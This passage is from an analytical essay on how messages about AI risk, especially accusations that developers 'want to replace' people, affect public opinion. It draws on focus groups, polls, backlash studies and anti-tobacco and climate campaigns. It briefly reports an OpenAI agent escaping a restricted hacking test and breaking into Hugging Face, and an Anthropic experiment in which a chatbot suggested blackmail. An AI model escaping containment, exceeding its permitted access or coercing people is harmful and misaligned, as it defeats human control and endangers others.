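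Small groups also can't show how common an opinion is. NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready to back Democrats* (2026) reports that in May, Engagious and the research firm Sago questioned 12 North Carolina voters who had switched from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Nine said they had become more anxious about the economy. Even if the 12 had been a random sample of such voters, the true share could have been anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

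Focus groups can show how people reason. One of the 12, Steve M., wanted AI "shut down" but thought that unlikely, so he hoped that world leaders would regulate it together. A poll might have counted him as a supporter of a ban or of regulation, depending on the question, and missed that he supports regulation because he thinks a ban is unlikely.

### When AI's builders give the warning

In the first round, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Conservatives may distrust technology executives, suspect them of exaggerating to make their products sound powerful, or find the prediction far-fetched whoever makes it. Engagious leans towards the last explanation, since it says participants saw the risks as conjecture.

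Dislike of Musk probably doesn't explain the result. In Diffusion and CPS Insights' British survey, 44% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, viewed him favourably, compared with 3% of Green supporters. If Americans divide similarly, his name should have helped with conservatives. But Engagious presented the three men together, so one speaker's appeal may have cancelled out another's.

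The story that replaced them began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to DW, OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment with limited internet access, but an agent escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody seems to have intended this. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to pass the test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

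The break-in was already public during Engagious's first round, but most people in the second round hadn't heard of it. Many were horrified, and several brought up films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. They were reacting to an early version of the story, because OpenAI and two independent research firms didn't publish their technical reports until 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

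Engagious credits the story with "a sizable persuasive effect". It may be right, but it changed several things at once. It dropped the executives, added the break-in, replaced a line about AI making people dumber, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Dropping three speakers who had failed to convince conservatives might have improved the script by itself. Engagious's summary also gives no dial scores or group sizes, so readers can't judge how large the improvement was.

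It's also unclear whether making catastrophe believable won any support for regulation. In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Someone who already wants a kill switch because of deepfakes doesn't need the Hugging Face story to persuade them. The story might matter more for a stricter policy, such as a ban on superintelligence, but that wasn't among the six.

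Conservatives preferred these specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, much like Johanna's readers who doubted that regulation would work. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. These objections are all about the remedy, so a more frightening description of AI wouldn't answer them.

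Engagious also tested a speech in favour of AI. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and economic growth, and didn't believe that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is mildly reassuring for campaigners who expect the industry to answer accusations by listing AI's benefits. But the industry can afford good scriptwriters, and would presumably drop the claims that participants doubted.

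### A warning and a confession

Engagious tested technologists' words only as warnings from worried experts, such as Altman saying that AI could cause a catastrophe. Listeners who hear such a warning have to decide whether the expert is right about the future. A replacement message would instead quote a technologist who looks forward to AI succeeding humanity. He would appear to be confessing an aim, and listeners would have to decide whether he means it.

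The two kinds of quotation, warnings and confessions, could persuade different people. A conservative who thinks technology executives are arrogant has a reason to ignore their warnings, but the same opinion makes it easier to believe a confession that one of them wants something terrible.

But a confession of what someone wants doesn't show that they can do it. If conservatives rejected the first script because superhuman AI sounded like fiction to them, they would see a man who hopes to build it as more of a crank than a threat. The Hugging Face story may have worked because it showed what AI systems can already do. If so, a campaigner might do best to tell that story before quoting the technologist, though nobody has tested that order.

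Listeners may also hear a speaker's warning as a confession. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults gave spoken answers to open questions, and a few remarked without prompting that even AI's builders don't seem to feel in control. The choice of speaker matters too. Opinions of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, depended more on what people already thought of Musk than on the product. If a test of the replacement message quotes someone that famous, the results could reflect his popularity instead of the message's effect.

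### Feeling replaceable

The line about AI making people dumber failed in the first round because participants who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber, although they did worry about children. In the second round, Engagious replaced it with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, especially with liberals.

"Dehumanizing" could describe losing a job to software, confiding in a chatbot instead of a friend, or having a program reject your job application. In the first two cases, software replaces a person, as a worker or as a companion, so the score suggests that people dislike what the replacement message describes. But the line includes no claim that anyone is dehumanizing people on purpose.

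In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, part of its 2025 research in five countries, people often talked about respect and about being replaceable. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that workers fear for their dignity as well as their wages. They also note that people worried about work even though American unemployment was only 4.2%, but that is weaker evidence, since someone with a secure job today can still fear losing it next year. If the researchers are right about dignity, "they want to replace you" might hurt in a way that "AI could reduce employment" does not, because it implies that someone considers the worker dispensable.

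When people in these groups worried about their jobs, they thought of retraining and seldom of politics. Campaigners could hope to change this by telling people that AI developers want to replace them, since retraining makes less sense as a response to someone who is trying to get rid of you than to a changing economy. But many of Seismic's respondents already felt they had no control over technology, and the accusation might only make such people feel more helpless.

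The North Carolina voters also felt helpless, but they wanted politicians to act. Rich Thau, Engagious's president, told NPR that they had "a sense of a lack of agency" and saw government as the only way to get anything meaningful done. The setting may explain some of the difference, since these voters had come to a discussion about Trump and the midterm elections and already had politicians on their minds.

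### A British message that corporations "want to replace" workers

Diffusion and CPS Insights dial-tested a message much closer to the replacement message than anything in Engagious's summary. YouGov surveyed British adults for them in November and December 2025, with an effective sample of 2,774 after weighting. Participants heard five policy messages in random order, rated each with a slider as they listened, and rated it again after they'd had time to think.

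| Message | Main concern | Remedy | Rating after reflection (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies use creative work without permission | Consent and payment | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Unsafe AI in Britain's digital infrastructure | A regulator that can test, audit and switch off systems | 72.7 |
| Workers | Global corporations "want to replace British workers with AI" | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 72.2 |
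| Long-term | Runaway risks from AI | Human control and safeguards now | Above 67.1 |
| Innovation and growth | Britain's chance to lead in trusted AI | Flexible rules based on risk | 67.1 |

The workers message has all four parts of a replacement message, including the accusation that developers intend to replace workers. It did well, but no better than the message about a regulator. Since everyone heard all five messages and the survey had no version of the workers message without the accusation, we can't tell from the ratings what the accusation added.

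The slider ratings are weak evidence against the replacement message. The average rose 12 points in the first ten seconds, during a patriotic opening. When the speaker accused corporations of wanting to replace British workers, ratings fell below the neutral 50 in two groups: older people who pay little attention to AI, and people with no settled view of it. Together, these groups make up 35% of the public. Ratings then recovered as the speaker described the remedy.

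Diffusion and CPS Insights think these listeners were objecting to the prospect of being replaced, not to the message. That is possible, but the slider was supposed to measure persuasiveness, and listeners who found the accusation unfair or hard to believe would also have moved it down. Accusations don't always lower ratings. When the speaker in the copyright message said "that's not progress; it's robbery", the average climbed 11.6 points in eight seconds, the steepest rise in any of the five messages. One difference is that "robbery" condemns something companies have already done, while "want to replace" requires listeners to accept a claim about motives.

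The study's five focus groups, held in April 2026 with 48 people in all, could have settled this, but the participants argued mostly about the message's patriotism. In two groups of professionals, five of nine people rejected the opening. "It's written about us," said Farah, who works for a council in Birmingham. Flora, an employment lawyer, suggested describing call centres, hospitals and warehouses instead: "Keep the substance. Lose the flag." The accusation seems to have drawn few complaints, but people may have been too annoyed by the patriotism to discuss it.

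The "long-term" message, about loss of control, had the lowest slider ratings throughout, although it overtook the innovation message once people had thought about it. In one focus group, Kirstie called this kind of argument "scaremongering" and compared it to the panic about computers failing in the year 2000. Freya said you could just "pull the plug out". The Hugging Face break-in three months later is fairly direct evidence against Freya's claim, because an agent that has escaped onto the internet is harder to unplug.

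### Billionaires as a common enemy

*What the UK public thinks about AI* recommends presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaires, and describes this as the only approach tested that appeals to both Green and Reform voters. The evidence comes from a survey question rather than a dial test. The question asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Overall, 63.5% chose reining in billionaires and 27.1% chose supporting business and engineers. Reining in billionaires had the support of 90% of Green voters and 55% of Reform voters.

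That is an impressive coalition, but the two options don't mention AI. They show that people who disagree about a great deal share a resentment of billionaires. That doesn't mean attacking billionaires would make them more supportive of AI regulation, and the experiments on blaming elites gave mixed results on this.

The claim that nothing else unites these voters also looks wrong. In the same survey, 85% of people wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. Reform had the support of 23% of the public, so if only half of its voters wanted such laws, about 95% of everyone else would have had to want them to reach 85%. A call for stronger laws therefore almost certainly has majority support in both parties already, without mentioning billionaires. Diffusion and CPS Insights also compared an argument for regulation based on wealth with one based on an AI takeover. Both easily beat an argument for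 innovation, and the takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument among the most populist groups, who should be the most receptive to an attack on billionaires.

There is better evidence that naming an opponent can matter. The researchers randomly divided the sample into three and asked how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. When the question mentioned no rival, 53% said it was very or extremely important. Adding "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" raised this by about ten points, to 63%, while adding "before China does" raised it only to 55%. But the question measured support for building AI, not regulating it, and objecting to reliance on a foreign supplier is different from objecting to being the target of someone's plan.

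The focus groups suggest why naming an opponent might help. The lead researcher traced how each participant got from a topic to what they thought was at stake. People who began with "the rich and powerful" tended to end up demanding action, while those who began with AI itself more often ended up feeling dread and giving up. The report therefore advises campaigners never to say "AI is taking your job", and to name the people responsible instead. This is plausible, and FrameWorks gives similar advice. But people who believe that governments can still act may be readier to look for someone to hold responsible. If so, naming a billionaire to someone who has already given up won't necessarily lead them to demand action.

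## Backlash: what has been measured and what is alleged

People who warn that a message about AI will cause a backlash may mean that audiences will give up, turn against regulation, stop trusting whoever warns them, or come to hate AI developers, or that opponents will respond with campaigns of their own. Strictly, a backlash is a measured shift away from the message's goal, or a measured loss of trust in the messenger, caused by the message itself. Opposing campaigns by technology companies don't meet that definition, and may even suggest that the companies think the message is working.

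No study appears to have looked for any of these reactions to a message about successionism. The table shows the closest evidence, which comes from studies of other warnings about AI.

| Alleged reaction | What researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Audiences turn against regulation | Support for regulation among people who read a warning and people who read nothing | Warnings raised support on average |
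| Audiences stop trusting the messenger | Credibility of frightening and hopeful articles; faith in science after an article about AI's risks | The frightening article seemed less credible, and faith in science fell slightly |
| Audiences become fatalistic | Intentions to read or talk about AI risks after a frightening article | Intentions rose slightly |
| Audiences become hostile to developers | Anger in general, but not at developers | Angrier people were more willing to act |
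| Opponents counterattack | Nothing on whether attacks on campaigners persuade voters | Unknown |

### Turning against regulation or the messenger

There is fairly good evidence that warnings about AI have not caused a general backlash against regulation. The 405-word risk article, Johanna's three articles and the pessimistic speech about automation all raised support for government action. If years of warnings had reduced Americans' support for regulation, Quinnipiac University would probably not have found such broad support for independent safety standards three weeks after Coxon's resignation.

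An average can hide a backlash in one group. Suppose a message wins over 10 of every 100 Democrats and loses 4 of every 100 Republicans. If there are equal numbers of each, support rises by three points overall but falls by four among Republicans, which hurts a campaigner who needs their votes. Any test of the replacement message should report its effect on each party separately.

Loss of trust is a more serious worry. In the British experiment with about 9,000 people, populist arguments lowered voters' opinions of the candidates who made them. No AI study seems to have tested whether a warning makes people trust a campaign group less the next time it speaks.

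Critics expect distrust because warnings about AI also advertise how powerful it is. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this argument about extinction warnings, and Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* makes it about alarm over AI "replacing humans". The Techdirt article borrows the idea from critics of the panic over Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, who pointed out that advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Similarly, the claim that AI will replace every worker may make a product more attractive to investors.

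Listeners who think developers are exaggerating to raise money can also dismiss the developers' statements when campaigners quote them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that safety advocates aren't trying to help the laboratories, but that many of them risk being "too cozy" with AI companies. Researchers could test how much the suspicion matters by showing all participants the same quotation and telling only half of them that the speaker owns shares in an AI company.

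### Fatalism and violence

After Coxon's post, Forlini (2026) complained that doomsday warnings leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next", though she presented this as her impression as a reporter. Aventine's *AI Doomerism Has Gone Mainstream* similarly suggests that "an IV drip of doom" may discourage action.

The limited evidence doesn't settle the matter. Readers of Johanna's fear article reported slightly stronger intentions, which you wouldn't expect from people who had given up. But she tested one article, and the complaint is about the effect of years of such articles. In a survey described by ScienceBlog, Menon and Zhang found that bringing the expected arrival of advanced AI closer didn't make people feel more urgency. That could reflect fatalism, disbelief or indifference. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly, over months of news,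 whether they think anything can be done.

In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that the authorities found a manifesto that warned of human extinction and threatened murder. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, responded that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticised both "doomers" and people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours at a beach house.

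Lehane is right that this suspect's writings repeated a common warning about AI, but that warning was about extinction, not about anyone wanting to replace people. We also can't tell from them whether calmer warnings would have stopped him. In a separate attack, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre. The note on the doorstep read "no data centers", an objection people can hold without any theory about superintelligence.

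Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist who studies extremism, instead blames "AI evangelism". He told The National (2026) that it inflames grievances because businessmen who present upheaval as inevitable can make vulnerable people desperate. His framework, as Tech Policy Press summarises it, traces grievances to changes in the economy, in state and institutional power, and in social and personal life. Losing work to AI would be an economic grievance and losing human company a social or personal one, so a replacement message could aggravate either. But this is a theory about what might lead to violence, and neither he nor Lehane cites an experiment on the effects of what people hear.

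Attacks are too rare for an experiment to detect a message's effect on them. Researchers could measure approval of violence instead, and should do so before a large campaign accuses named people of wanting to replace humanity. Such a campaign would give listeners individuals to hate, which carries a risk that warnings about a technology mostly avoid.

The fear of violence can also discredit peaceful campaigners. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) argues that US intelligence documents about "anti-tech violent extremist activity" make it easier to silence people who protest against data centres. Nobody seems to have tested whether the label turns the public against these protesters.

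### Replacement language in public

In 2025, billboards in San Francisco and New York advertised Replacement.AI, a satirical company whose website described humans as "no longer necessary". The satire included an invented chief executive called Dan and a form on which visitors could "beg for a place in our bunker", but the website also carried real quotations, such as Altman's statement that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world". Landymore reports in *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard* that many people who saw the advertisements online did not realise they were satire.

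Their mistake suggests they found it believable that a company would boast about replacing people, which fits what most Americans told CBS News about AI companies' motives. It doesn't show whether they became more supportive of regulation. The satire could also do some harm, because people who learn that one outrageous statement was a hoax may doubt the next one, even if it's genuine.

Landymore partly excuses them because real companies advertise in much the same way. The start-up Artisan had put up billboards telling employers to "Stop Hiring Humans". For campaigners, this is close to an ideal quotation about replacing workers, because a company selling AI states the aim itself. But Landymore thinks the advertisement was obviously meant to stir up controversy, so it may be better evidence of what Artisan would say for attention than of what it planned to do. It also has nothing to do with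 replacing humanity as a species.

The Future of Life Institute's own campaign uses gentler language. *'Protect what's human'*, by Combs, describes the $8 million of advertising that the institute funded in early 2026. One advertisement asks whether the next generation will grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates, and says that machines can't raise children. Another says that "our hands built America" and that those hands must build what comes next. The advertisements are about replacing companions and workers, but neither script that Combs quotes accuses anyone of wanting this. So even if these advertisements proved persuasive, we would learn little about the effect of the full message that AI developers want to replace people.

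No result has appeared, and comparing polls from before and after the campaign wouldn't show its effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that three separate trackers recorded American opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, while the advertisements were running. Someone who looked only at the dates could credit the campaign with that shift, although its scripts were about children and work. The institute could have learned much more by running the advertisements in randomly chosen cities and then polling people there and elsewhere.

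The interview that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in November 2026 is blunter than either advertisement. Tao Lin, the Anthropic researcher who said people should be angry at him, also told viewers that AI will be able to "defeat you, personally, very soon". According to Teslo, when Lin was asked whether the anger worried him, he replied that he lives in a bubble and "won't meet those people". He was much less sure that AI would do anything like replace the human species than that it would cause unemployment, and he put the chance of AI taking over at less than 50%.

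The interview spread widely on X, but the Blue Rose poll that Teslo discusses alongside it didn't test its effect. *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"* (Wilkins, 2026) treats Lin's remarks as hype, a reaction that should worry campaigners. Wilkins points out that Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares and was days away from selling shares to the public. Inviting public anger is an odd way to advertise, although investors might hear the same remarks differently. Lin's apparent indifference could make viewers believe him more, or make them dislike him.

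### Why views aren't persuasion

Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and a similar one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Since the posts were so alike, the quality of the argument can't explain much of the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that the backlash against data centres had prepared the audience. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it, whether or not it's true.

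How many views a video gets also depends on who distributes it. The British campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. View counts don't measure how many viewers changed their minds.

A widely shared post can help campaigners who want a law even if it doesn't persuade the public, because politicians read the same posts. Within about two days of Coxon's resignation, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British Labour MP had proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Neither reaction shows that voters had changed their minds.

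### An echo of the "Great Replacement"

The phrase "they want to replace you" also resembles the much older "Great Replacement", a white nationalist conspiracy theory which holds that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. Joe Allen, an ally of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, made the connection openly in a debate in Dallas in September 2026. He called AI "the greater replacement" and described AI systems as "algorithmic immigrants" who would take Americans' jobs, according to Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’*. He also compared objecting to a data centre with objecting to a mosque.

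The two accusations have the same four parts, with the important difference that some technologists do say they welcome machine successors. Listeners who hear only a slogan may not know that. Some may recoil because it sounds like racist propaganda, and others may find it attractive for the same reason. Gizmodo judged from the applause that the audience in Dallas moved towards Allen, but applause at a right-wing group's event is poor evidence about anyone else, and Allen was also arguing about surveillance and data centres.

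Campaigners could cheaply test whether the echo matters by showing people the slogan and asking what it brings to mind before asking about any policy. Until someone does, campaigners who want support from both parties would be wise to say who they think wants to build what, and to avoid immigration metaphors.

### The case against testing messages

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will alarm it. ITIF made a similar objection when it accused Blue Rose of using polls as propaganda. Ng respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. When campaigners make an argument, he asks whether they hold their position consistently or just promote whatever currently works. He fears a repeat of what happened to nuclear power. In his account, oil companies spread exaggerated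 fears, the industry stalled, and millions of people died early from air pollution caused by other fuels.

That's a reasonable test, and some campaigners would struggle with it. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children partly because extinction doesn't mobilise people. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail, and it flopped. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video got 10 million views. The new title was based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, but he chose it because it attracted viewers.

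However, testing how to explain a belief is different from testing which belief to profess. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, told an audience of video makers that ordinary people don't understand the field's jargon, so he tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." Someone choosing a message from the test rankings would be unlikely to pick that one. And for a person who sincerely worries about both unemployment and extinction, leading with unemployment is a choice of emphasis, not a deception. Ng's objection is strongest when campaigners make a claim they don't believe or use a figure they can't support, like the one about 75% of jobs in the Blue Rose script.

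Ng was also too quick to say that his side had beaten back the extinction argument, since most Americans told Quinnipiac six months later that they were concerned about a threat to human survival.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the broader accusation, as summarised by Ben's Bites, that AI safety groups test messages to manipulate the public into accepting a fringe idea and to win severe restrictions, such as surveillance and criminal penalties for AI research. She has also mapped hundreds of these groups and traced much of their money to a few donors, who she says have spent over $1 billion. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, took up her research and blamed "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United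 States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Donors did spend the money, but it explains little of what the public thinks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they spent most of the past decade trying to influence universities, AI laboratories and governments, and turned to mass audiences only recently. The whole $8 million campaign comes to less than 1% of Weiss-Blatt's total. The public's fears also fit Sacks's theory badly. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the movement to which many of these donors belong), pointed out that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job loss, not the catastrophes that worry the billionaires. Extinction came last in the American ranking, which is not what we would expect if the donors had bought public opinion.

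The comparison with China is also weak, because the two countries differ in much more than their charities. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, Sacks himself offers another explanation, that the companies' own chief executives are "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Both causes could be at work, but the more of the backlash the executives account for, the less can be attributed to the donors. The donors' share will become harder to judge as campaigners adopt messages about jobs and children, because any effect of those messages will look like worries the public already had.

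Open Philanthropy, the largest funder on Weiss-Blatt's map, replied that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits. Adelstein added that a risk isn't less serious because some rich people believe in it. He is right, but viewers might still care who paid for an advertisement. An experiment could test this by telling only half of them who the funder was.

Super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump have attacked safety campaigners as "doomers" who want rules that favour Anthropic. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, says spending by both sides has polarised policymakers. Such polarisation could be a drawback of the replacement message even if voters like it, because passing a law requires legislators who haven't already picked a side. The Future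 of Life Institute answers that it is "pro-human", not anti-technology, and points to supporters ranging from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon.

### Developers change their tone

During 2026, several AI executives began talking less freely about replacing workers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools" in 2024. Early in 2026 he predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, but he later distinguished tasks from jobs. Altman said in 2023 that jobs would "definitely" go away, "full stop". By 2026 he was "delighted" that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. Lehane, who now wants calmer language, argued in 2025 for being "straight up" about who might lose their jobs.

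Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* attributes the CEOs' softer language to AI's unpopularity, and especially to people's success in blocking data centres. Wilkins, in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode*, also links it to growing public grievance, but allows that Altman may simply have changed his mind. The State of AI suggests that bankers wanted the companies to soften their language before selling shares to the public. Altman's own explanation is that the job losses hadn't arrived.

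Public reaction probably played some part in executives' gentler tone. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election, which gives them an obvious reason to sound less threatening. But a gentler tone doesn't necessarily mean that a company has changed what it is building, and there is no evidence linking the change in tone to campaigners' messages in particular.

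The replacement message is harder to use because a campaigner who quotes Altman's statements from 2023 can expect OpenAI to respond with his statements from 2026. A realistic experiment would show participants both.

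## Whether naming an intention adds to a warning

Campaigners have accused other industries of bad intentions for decades, and researchers have tested the effects of some of those accusations better than they have yet tested any about AI. The most evidence comes from tobacco.

### What cigarette companies want from teenagers

Florida's health department launched an anti-smoking campaign called "truth" in 1998. The American Legacy Foundation, created through a legal settlement with the tobacco companies, took it national in 2000. The advertisements attacked the tobacco industry instead of telling teenagers not to smoke. Some used the industry's own past statements, much as campaigners now quote AI developers. In the best-known advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to show how many people tobacco kills in a day.

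CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department archive of programme evaluations, describes two studies of the national campaign. In the first, Matthew Farrelly and his co-authors compared 210 television markets, some of which received many more of the advertisements than others. Between 1999 and 2002, the share of students who had smoked in the past month fell from 25.3% to 18.0%. They estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6% without the campaign, which would make the campaign responsible for about 22% of the decline. In the second, *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009) followed about 8,900 adolescents. Among 20-year-olds who had never smoked, 6.8% started. The researchers estimated that 8.5% would have started without the campaign.

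Those are impressive results for advertising, even though the markets weren't chosen at random. They were also expensive. Florida's original programme had a $78 million budget, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, almost ten times what the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign cost in early 2026. But both studies compared more exposure to the campaign with less, so they estimate a persuasion effect. They can't show the incremental effect of attacking the industry, because the same advertisements also showed death and disease, as with the body bags, which both accused the industry and warned about its product.

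A rival campaign that blamed nobody seems to offer the missing comparison. Philip Morris paid for "Think. Don't Smoke", which showed wholesome teenagers explaining why they didn't smoke. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) surveyed about 16,300 students three times for *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*. Non-smokers who often saw "truth" had 25% lower odds of taking up smoking than those who rarely saw it. Seeing the Philip Morris campaign made no detectable difference to those odds, and was associated with higher odds of intending to smoke soon. We can't credit the accusation with the whole gap, because a cigarette company has little reason to make a good anti-smoking advertisement.

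The survey results also depend on memory, and teenagers who dislike smoking may remember anti-smoking advertisements better. Davis and colleagues had data from a better test, in which researchers randomly chose which of several matched communities would get extra "truth" advertising. The extra advertising barely changed how many students noticed the campaign, and smoking did not differ significantly between the communities afterward.

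Randomised experiments on individual advertisements offer less evidence that accusing the industry works. Pechmann and Reibling (2006), in *Antismoking advertisements for youths*, showed each of 1,725 Californian ninth-graders one of nine videotapes of a television programme, with different advertisements in the breaks. Advertisements about young people with serious tobacco-related diseases reduced most viewers' intention to smoke, but those attacking the industry did not significantly reduce it. With about 190 students per tape, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result would have surprised campaigners who had relied on ratings, because young people in an earlier study publicised by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids listed "industry manipulation themes" among the things that made them stop and think about not using tobacco.

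Pechmann and Reibling also found that the advertisements about victims strengthened viewers' feelings against the industry, which may matter more for AI. Teenagers who saw someone their own age dying apparently blamed the industry without being prompted. Most Americans already believe that AI companies want to replace workers, so a plain but vivid story about a person who lost her job to software might make them as angry as an explicit accusation would.

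In *Testing antismoking messages for Air Force trainees*, Popova, Linde and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment on 782 US Air Force trainees. Some saw advertisements about the tobacco industry's deceptions, and others saw advertisements that also covered the health effects of smoking. Both sets reduced trainees' stated chance of smoking in the next year, but only the combined set also made cigarettes seem more harmful and made trainees less likely to say they would accept one from a friend. Adding health warnings to an accusation therefore seems to help. Campaigners deciding whether to mention AI developers' intentions need to know what an accusation adds to a warning, which the experiment didn't test because no group saw the same health warnings without the industry in them. It also randomised 19 classroom groups rather than individuals, and the share of men ranged from 57% to 86% between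 conditions.

Anti-tobacco campaigns may be able to teach people a claim about motives. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, a review of earlier research, includes a comparison of states with and without aggressive campaigns against the industry. Young adults in the campaigning states had 1.6 times the odds of believing that cigarette companies target teenagers "to replace smokers who die", though the states may have differed before any campaign began. The claim is also an imperfect parallel to the one about AI developers, because cigarette companies presumably did not want to lose the customers they were replacing.

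### Exposés of junk food and social media

Two sets of experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the accusation, because they compared an exposé with both an ordinary warning and no message. In the first, described in The Psychologist, researchers randomly assigned more than 500 Texan eighth-graders to read an exposé of the food industry's manipulative marketing, read a standard health appeal, or get no treatment. The exposé improved boys' choices in the school cafeteria for at least three months. According to the Institute for Optimum Nutrition, girls reacted more negatively to junk food after reading the exposé, but their purchases were similar whichever text they had read.

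The second set, *Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021), involved 2,733 American high-school students. One message described the long-term benefits of avoiding social media. The other described how companies keep people hooked, for example by making refreshing a feed feel like playing a slot machine. The message about companies motivated students more, and three months later the students who received it were still more aware of addictive design.

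These results are encouraging for campaigners who want to expose a plan. But the exposés also appealed to teenagers' sense of justice and their dislike of being controlled, and the social media text presented cutting back as part of a movement (Pittwire, 2021). A standard health appeal does none of these things. Teenagers could also defy the companies immediately, by putting down the crisps or the phone. A voter who hears that developers want to replace her can't stop them by changing her own habits. She needs a law, and exposing a plan may not affect support for laws the way it affects personal habits.

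### Blaming oil companies

Climate campaigners do want laws, and accusing companies has worked less well for them. In October 2021, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about climate change before and after they read about an investigation into what Exxon knew. Afterwards, 62% agreed that the government and the public should hold oil and gas companies accountable, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Poll*. Everyone read the same text, so there was no comparison group, although Vice took the poll as a sign that compelling evidence can persuade people. The share of Republicans who said climate change does not exist rose from 14.7% to 18.0%. If about 300 participants were Republicans, the increase was about ten people, too few to call a backlash.

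Randomised experiments have mostly found no detectable effect. Schwartz et al. (2024) told people in the United States, India and South Africa about the movement to sell off shares in fossil-fuel companies, and across four studies this had no detectable effect on support for climate policy. Participants generally believed what they read, so the researchers conclude that people's climate preferences are "sticky". But hearing that universities are selling their shares is a mild form of blame. In another American experiment, a blunter message accusing elites of ignoring what citizens want didn't change support for climate policy either. A third experiment blamed manufacturers instead of consumers for plastic waste and found no significant effect on support for rules on manufacturers, but with 113 participants it could have detected only a very large one.

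Dislike of big companies can even turn people against regulation. In an experiment on climate rules, distaste for large corporations increased opposition to climate action among people who were told that large firms cope with regulation more easily than small ones. This is a risk for AI campaigners, because their opponents already say that safety rules would favour Anthropic, and a message that makes voters angrier at AI companies could make that argument more effective.

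Even good climate messages have only small effects. Across 76 American experiments with about 76,000 participants, the average effect on attitudes was 0.08 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who answer yes to a question from 60% to 64%. The effect was smaller on policy support than on belief in climate change. The type of message made no significant difference.

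### Secret aims and stated ones

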